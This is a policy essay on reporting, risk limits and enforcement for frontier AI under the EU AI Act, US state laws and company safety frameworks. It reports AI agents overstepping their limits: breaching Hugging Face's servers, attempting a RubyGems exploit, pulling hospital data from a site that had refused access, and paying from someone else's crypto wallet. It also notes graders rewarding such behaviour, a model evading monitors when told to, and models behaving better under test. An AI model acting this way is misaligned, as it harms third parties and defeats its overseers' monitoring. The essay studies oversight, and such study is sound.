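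Each side can find support in the Act. Recital 97, in the preamble, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but the next sentence excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping. Article 2(8) similarly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that OpenAI's test stopped being laboratory work when agents entered another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that this was not testing in real-world conditions because nobody had planned it as such.

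The duty to notify the European Commission about a large model also suggests that legislators did not mean to ignore a model until its release, because that duty can arise before training has finished. On the wording alone, though, the research exemption seems the stronger argument for a model that a company never intends to sell. The question will probably stay open until a suitable case reaches the EU's Court of Justice.

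The exemption makes more sense for a prototype that stays in the laboratory than for an agent that can leave it. Developers often remove safeguards from internal models to measure the models' capabilities. After the breach, OpenAI ran a similar test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A rule that applies only from release would therefore miss the period when a model is most likely to cause trouble.

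The wiki fits the EU rules badly for a different reason. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a website full of agents' messages is not clearly either. It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported the case. TNW writes that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. TNW's account is more specific, but Regnier would not give the date of the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, as the Act requires.

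Euractiv also confirmed with the Commission that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have decided that neither a website full of messages nor an unproven attempt to exploit a flaw counts as a serious incident. That would be a strict but defensible reading of Article 3(49), since the definition requires that harm has occurred.

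### Late discovery and inquiries by invitation

Every deadline in these rules starts when a company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. In 2026 companies often did not know for weeks or months, and New York's shorter deadline makes little difference if a company takes two months to notice an incident.

Better monitoring could have saved far more time. OpenAI had software to monitor its models' written reasoning but was not running it on the tests that led to the breach. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the most severe kind unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

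Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and outsiders published the wiki and RubyGems cases. But an OpenAI team had seen a related warning sign in late May, before any of these outsiders spoke up. The company had some of the information it needed but failed to get it to the people who could have stopped the tests. A duty to report near misses might have helped indirectly, because a company that must decide within days whether to report an event has to show it to somebody senior.

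METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI's premises for six days, at the company's invitation. No public body sent investigators, as one would after an air crash whether or not the airline wanted them. OpenAI chose the period the three would examine, which excluded most of the warning signs during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's response to the breach and its plans for preventing another.

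OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although it had agreed that the investigators could describe these terms. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They write that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report contains a good deal that is uncomfortable for OpenAI. It is still much better evidence than the company's word alone, but a government investigator with legal powers would not have had to consider whether companies would invite them back.

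The Decoder reports that METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. GovAI notes that even in the EU, where OpenAI did report the breach, the rules do not require an independent investigation.

### OpenAI's disclosure standard

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six earlier cases. Any employee can flag a possible case, and the company's safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. An incident can qualify even if it hurt no one and isn't part of a pattern, and it can come from any stage between development and public use, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). In these respects the standard is much broader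 than California's law, and it would clearly cover the wiki.

The deadlines depend on how much work a case needs. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no fixed timetable for complex ones, Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports. The company said the Hugging Face breach would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the most serious incidents, especially those that affect other organisations, have no deadline. OpenAI could promise a brief notice within a few days and give the details later, since a full investigation takes time.

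By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest four, which all happened in June. OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused it access. In another, an agent found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish its task.

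In both cases the agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should proceed, but went ahead anyway. An automated grader marked some of the answers in the hospital case as correct, so training could have reinforced the behaviour. Other developers can use details like these to check whether their own graders reward the same thing. None of the three US state laws would require a company to publish such details.

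OpenAI warns that the cases do not show how often its models misbehave. They are only the ones it found and decided to publish, and the total will rise as it searches old records. A rival that publishes nothing may have better-behaved models, or it may not have looked. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI to follow the standard, because they cannot check which cases staff flagged and the company withheld. OpenAI could make the standard more binding by adding its deadlines to the safety framework that California requires the company to publish and follow.

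### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI proposes changes to the reporting rules in both the EU and the US states. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong in 2026:

| Recommendation | What it could have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Officials could have learned about the wiki and RubyGems without proof of harm |
| Include training, testing and internal use | OpenAI could not have argued that a research model was exempt |
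| Require independent investigations of the most serious cases | Investigators would not have depended on an invitation from OpenAI |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent is responsible | Hugging Face might have been able to contact OpenAI before 20 July |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI would have had to save the agents' first message board before a repair cleared it |
| Test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | Staff might have had less reason to fear disclosing the wiki |
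| Require repair plans, check them, and share lessons across the industry | Other developers could have checked their own tests for impossible tasks |

The recommendation on internal use is probably the most urgent, because it closes a gap that a company can exploit by not releasing a model. Identifying agents will be harder. A company can label the traffic that leaves its network, but an agent that has escaped its restrictions may also avoid the label or use somebody else's account. Labels would still help in milder cases, where an agent ends up on a website without trying to hide.

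Even together, the seven changes would not require a company to look for misbehaviour. A developer with weak monitoring would find and report fewer incidents, and so appear safer than a careful rival. OpenAI's August proposal to California, to require monitoring during training and testing, would fill much of this gap. A duty to report would still be necessary, because without one the results of the monitoring would stay inside the company.

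### The costs of wider reporting

An office that receives too many reports may overlook the important ones. The 19 cases OpenAI published cover a little over nine months, or about two a month. Ten developers reporting at that rate would send an office about 20 reports a month, which a small expert staff could read. The real number could be much higher, because OpenAI selected its cases and because a broad rule might cover every cheating attempt in every test. The number also depends on whether a law counts each attack or each agent involved. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but officials need only one report about the attack.

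Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring rapid reports only for the most severe events and letting companies describe the rest in periodic summaries. They would also let an agency change the list of reportable events, so that it could drop a type of behaviour once it was well understood. This is sensible, but the agency would need enough expertise to know when that point has come. The same flexibility could also let an official friendly to the companies shrink the list until it covers almost nothing.

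A stronger objection is that a full report on a breach may expose attack methods and trade secrets. The OpenAI case suggests that staged disclosure can address much of this problem. The company told a software supplier about the flaws its agents had found and left the supplier's name out of its first announcement. For the METR investigation, OpenAI limited the public version of the report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

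Some risk remains, because every office that holds such reports is a target for spies and criminals. That is a reason for officials to pass on less technical detail. A warning that agents may attack outside systems when they cannot solve a task would help other developers without helping an attacker much. Arnold and Llerena also want reports to reach federal officials and allied governments, which have more expertise than a state emergency office. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements.

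The objection about candour is the hardest to answer. A company that must report what its tests reveal has a reason to test less or to avoid writing down what it finds. Companies that volunteer information already attract more criticism than those that stay silent, and OpenAI's managers may well feel that their 19 reports have brought more trouble than credit. A law that sets minimum tests for every company weakens this incentive, because companies can no longer avoid bad news by skipping those tests, though they could still carry them out half-heartedly.

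GovAI's answer is legal protection for prompt and honest reports, similar to the waiver for US pilots. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that existing proposals for reporting systems can have different and even conflicting goals. Officials should protect people who admit to a failure if they want to learn from it, but they may need to use a company's admission as evidence to hold it responsible. Representative Moran's bill is a reasonable compromise, because a victim such as Hugging Face could still sue on other evidence. GovAI recommends only a trial of such protection, which seems right, because pilots' experience may be a poor guide to how a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will behave.

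## Limits on acceptable risk

Stopping OpenAI from running the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach would have taken a risk limit, not just a duty to report. A legislature can ban a particular use of AI or a whole class of systems, and a regulator or a company can set a capability threshold or a maximum probability of harm. So far, lawmakers have mostly banned uses, while companies have written their own capability thresholds. No government has set a maximum acceptable probability that a frontier model causes a catastrophe.

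### The EU's tiers and acceptance criteria

The EU AI Act sorts most AI systems by their use. Its bans on a short list of practices have applied since February 2025. Employers, for example, may not use AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal if they meet requirements such as data quality and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfake generators belong to a lower tier, where the main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Most other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk and carry almost no duties.

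A ban on a particular use is fairly easy to enforce because nobody has to estimate a probability. An employer who runs banned software breaks the law whether or not it harms anyone. Such bans work poorly for a frontier model, which has thousands of uses and can do damage before its developer has sold it for any of them. The Act therefore requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not set a limit on how much may remain.

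Under the code of practice, a company that signs the safety chapter defines its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. It must set measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also allow a margin for error. The company may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

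OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet this requirement, has three tiers for cyberattacks. In the highest, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI can still sell a model in that tier if it decides that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but it gives no figure for that level. The public document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release.

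The code constrains companies by requiring them to justify to the AI Office any decision to release a model that doesn't meet their own criteria. But a company with lax criteria can meet them more easily than a company with strict ones.

### The Seoul commitments

The idea that companies should say in advance what they would refuse to do gained official backing at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or in other ways. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

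Governments at the summit also declared their intention to identify such thresholds, but companies identified most of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of 12 companies and found conditions for halting development in eight of them. The policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none. A policy without such a condition may still improve a company's testing, but is hard to call a limit on risk.

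### Three company thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set several thresholds. The table gives one from each company's policy: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Threshold | What happens when a model crosses it | Who may change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
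| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Stronger security and monitoring, and outside review of any heavily redacted risk report; a delay only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them |
| OpenAI | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Development halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards | An internal safety group advises, and the company's leaders decide under the oversight of a board committee |
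| Google DeepMind | A model gives people with modest resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to add severe expected harm | Stronger security, and release only after an internal body accepts the safeguards | The company, through its own governance bodies |

No outside authority has to approve a change to any of these policies. California's law lets a large developer weaken a threshold as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

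### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The company dropped the unconditional version of this commitment in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

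Anthropic now divides its policy into measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. If a model crosses the AI research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay it in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has yet to match them. The promise does not cover a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

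GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not follow. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The old promise would have been worth more to the public only if Anthropic had been willing to keep it when doing so was hardest.

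The threshold has been hard to define. Suppose that in a normal year developers gain a factor of 3 from more computation and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, or 9 altogether. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' gains in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress does not speed up because something else is holding it back. In November METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as before. That would put the company close to the threshold, but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it.

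Other revisions to Anthropic's policy have loosened some requirements and tightened others. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to prevent. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a released model for the first time. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, but stopped guaranteeing most staff access to the full versions.

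### OpenAI's threshold in practice

OpenAI's rule looks like the strictest of the three because it contains the words "halt further development". It applies to models at "Critical", the higher of two levels in the company's framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level for cyberattacks.

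OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. After the Hugging Face breach, it had already stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released the model two days later.

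Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The framework required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that work resumed as each safeguard came into place. But some development of Astra continued in August while the company was still deciding what the safeguards should be. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. The rule slowed the company's work, at considerable expense, but did not fully stop it.

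OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for releasing Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when it had no production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

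This is a real improvement, but the framework doesn't specify whether 91.5% is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". If the company had named a figure in advance, outsiders could have compared the result with it.

The 2025 version had itself loosened an earlier rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but now allowed the release of "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. The older rule scored risk after safeguards, so this change was smaller than it sounds. A more important change was a new clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the reduction, remain more protective than the rival and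 judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. It published the first version in May 2024, and the September 2025 version included explicit decisions about whether a model's risk was acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 the company introduced "tracked capability levels" alongside its existing critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update, considers it an improvement but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

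### Catastrophic risk in US state law

The three US state laws define catastrophic risk by the severity of the disaster, which would have to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They set no maximum probability for such a disaster. A developer that put the chance at 20% could still release its model under these laws, provided it reported its assessment honestly and followed its own safety framework.

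New York came closest to setting a cap on risk. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained a similar ban. New York's legislators gave up the ban in their December agreement with Governor Hochul, who preferred California's disclosure law, and the final text contains no equivalent.

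"Unreasonable risk" is a familiar idea in accident law. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a developer $20 million and reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 percentage point. The delay would prevent $100 million of damage on average, so releasing the model without it looks unreasonable. But the developer would have to guess what probability a court would later accept. A numerical limit would remove that uncertainty if anyone could measure the risk.

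### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examined how other industries set limits on acceptable risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

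Regulators set widely different limits on the probability of accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator would therefore have no standard figure to copy.

A regulator can compare each new model's estimated risk with a numerical limit, or use the limit to set a capability threshold. For example, suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people, and that 50 groups a year attempt such an attack. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 2 in a million (1/10,000 divided by 50). Biologists would have to work out which abilities would help a group more than that, and those abilities would become the threshold.

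If 500 groups were trying instead of 50, the same threshold would permit ten times the intended risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that no single organisation has all the necessary information. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them.

A limit also needs a baseline. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that a new model adds. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if the baseline includes what competitors' models will soon make possible, each company can defend a reckless release by pointing to the others' models.

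### What 3,000 successful tests can prove

The rule of three, a standard approximation in statistics, shows how hard it is to verify a very low failure rate by testing. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

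(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, the true rate could therefore still be about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers gave a model with that failure rate a million comparable tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 of them. A developer would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to show by testing alone that the rate was below one in a billion.

The same calculation applies to Astra's perfect record in the simulated breach. If OpenAI ran the simulation 300 times, that record would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

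Real tests are weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Asking a model 3,000 versions of the same question does not give 3,000 independent trials, and the questions may not resemble those it will get in use. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and an attacker will search for an approach that works rather than choose one at random.

Aircraft engineers test components, build in backups and combine the failure rates, rather than flying a plane for 3 billion hours. If each of three independent systems fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). But if 1% of the first system's failures have a cause that also disables the other two, all three will fail together about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

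AI developers also combine safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers and monitoring its reasoning. Nobody knows how often these fail together. A cleverly worded request might get past both the model and the filter, especially if the developer trained them on similar data. Until researchers can measure such shared causes of failure, multiplying the separate failure rates will greatly underestimate the risk that all the safeguards fail at once.

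### The case for a number anyway

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a model may go ahead. They still recommend that companies set numerical limits on risk, use them to choose capability thresholds, and treat them as one of several considerations in major decisions.

Their main reason is that a risk limit deals directly with harm to society, whereas computation and capabilities are only proxies for it. A limit may therefore bring companies' decisions closer to what society would accept. Writing the limit down in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after testing that whatever it found was tolerable. A common unit lets people compare dangers. Without one, a developer might spend heavily on preventing a remote biological risk while neglecting a likelier cyberattack. A numerical limit also lets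 engineers find the cheapest way to meet it, so it should stay useful longer than a list of required safeguards.

A risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outsiders make some of the estimates and having different people judge each step of a scenario. This would make manipulation harder, but a regulator would still need enough expertise to check the reasoning. Choosing a limit also means weighing lives against benefits, so Koessler and colleagues think governments have a better claim than companies to set it.

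Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is equivalent to a risk of about 1% a year for every person alive. That is 100 times the level the British nuclear industry treats as unacceptable for a member of the public. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 0.005% a year, which is half the unacceptable level but about 50 times the broadly acceptable one. The comparison is crude, because the British figures apply to one plant and the estimates to all of AI, and the AI risk would not be spread evenly over the years. But it suggests that even a risk as low as the superforecasters' estimate would justify a good deal of spending on safety.

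Regulators could sensibly start by requiring companies to submit a numerical risk estimate with their reasoning, and by ordering a closer review when the estimate exceeds a set level. This would build experience without relying on the ability to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, which nobody yet has.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Some people want limits that don't depend on a company's estimates. In September 2025, scientists and politicians called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Their examples included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without authorisation.

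By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, and with less than a month left they were very unlikely to. The closest precedent is a narrower statement from November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not a binding treaty. The UN's scientific panel on AI can assess evidence of danger but cannot make rules.

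A ban on nuclear use is relatively simple to define, but a ban on self-replication is harder because loose wording would cover a laboratory experiment in which a model copies its supposed weights as well as a real escape. The deadline may have helped by forcing campaigners to be specific, but it has not produced a limit that any company must obey.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules. MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. In a statement from Sanders's office, Casar said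 cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than the usual meaning of the word, and a court might decide that some models already on sale fit it. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It describes the danger better, but nobody could safely run a full test for it.

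The bill has little chance of passing before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its main weakness as policy is that a US law could not stop development in other countries. Sanders acknowledged this by calling for a ban "at home and around the world".

### Agreed pacing and Anthropic's delay

The day after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the three state legislators behind the existing frontier laws (Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois) urged the leading developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, with third parties to verify compliance, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation, but companies could start on it at once, and they expected AI to advance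 faster than governments could act. Amodei published his own pacing proposal eight days later.

The legislators did not suggest a speed. One possible measure is the combined gain from computation and algorithms that Anthropic uses in its example. At a factor of 9 a year, developers would achieve an 81-fold gain in two years. If they agreed to a maximum factor of 3 a year, the same gain would take four years, leaving two more for safety research. Outside inspectors could check computation far more easily than algorithms, so a company might restrict its computation as agreed but improve its algorithms faster than the limit allows.

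Anthropic took a small step on its own on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a delay aimed at the feedback loop in which AI helps build its successors.

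Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The figure comes from a model, not observation, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The delay may be more useful than that if Anthropic fixes a weakness in its security before training the next model. But a delay at one company does very little to slow the whole field unless the others join it.

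## Inspection, penalties and the power to stop a model

Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes because nobody outside the company ordered it. A rule binds a developer more firmly if someone else can discover a breach and impose a penalty greater than the savings. If breaking a rule saves a company G, and the company has a probability p of being caught and fined F, the fine deters a company that considers only money when p × F is greater than G, and not otherwise.

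Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could save $10 million by skipping a safety test it had promised to run. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, so a chance of detection above about 0.7% would be enough to deter it. Managers also care about their reputation and about not hurting people, so this calculation understates what holds them back. But no fine can reverse a catastrophe, so for the worst risks an authority also needs the power to stop a model.

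### The European Commission's powers

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. In order of severity, the Commission can:

1. Request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
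2. Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or a systemic risk needs investigating.
3. Request corrective measures, including safeguards where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk.
4. Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

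The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request for information, access or a corrective measure, even though the word "request" sounds optional. Oddly, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission requests new safeguards against systemic risk, but allows it to request the withdrawal of a model wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, since it is the harsher step.

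The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are evaluating a model demand its weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This is close to the employee-like access that Amodei proposed in September, except that the company cannot withdraw it. Officials can also make the provider switch off logging, so that it cannot see what they test and then train the model to pass those tests. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

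The Commission has more power to inspect an AI model than to inspect the company that provides it. Mondaq describes a power to visit premises and interview people in investigations of certain AI systems, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar power for models. To find out which manager had seen a warning, for example, an official would have to ask in writing.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must make a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act, based on evidence that looks sufficient before anyone has fully tested it. The Commission therefore could not issue such an order against a dangerous model if its provider had done everything the Act requires. This gap may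 be small in practice, because the duty to reduce systemic risk is broad.

Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

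### The first requests and the expected investigations

The European Commission prefers to start with informal technical dialogues with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). It reserves its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough.

The AI Office first used its formal powers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests for information on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*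 (2026) places on the weekend of 29 August.

In the first enforcement of the Act, one set of requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set concerned copyright and went to a larger group, more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was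 assessing the replies.

Both companies will probably invoke the Act's exemption for research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gives a partial answer, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Timing may also be a problem, because agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and courts dislike retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued into August, such as an uncorrected, inadequate risk assessment.

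### Penalties and audits in the US states

In California only the attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law without risking this penalty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. No official in California, New York or Illinois can order a developer to withdraw a model under these laws.

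The table compares the maximum fines for one violation, using an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million, or $17.25 million.

| Company's annual revenue | California maximum | Share of revenue | EU maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $17.25 million | 3.45% |
| $5 billion | $1 million | 0.02% | $150 million | 3% |
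| $50 billion | $1 million | 0.002% | $1.5 billion | 3% |

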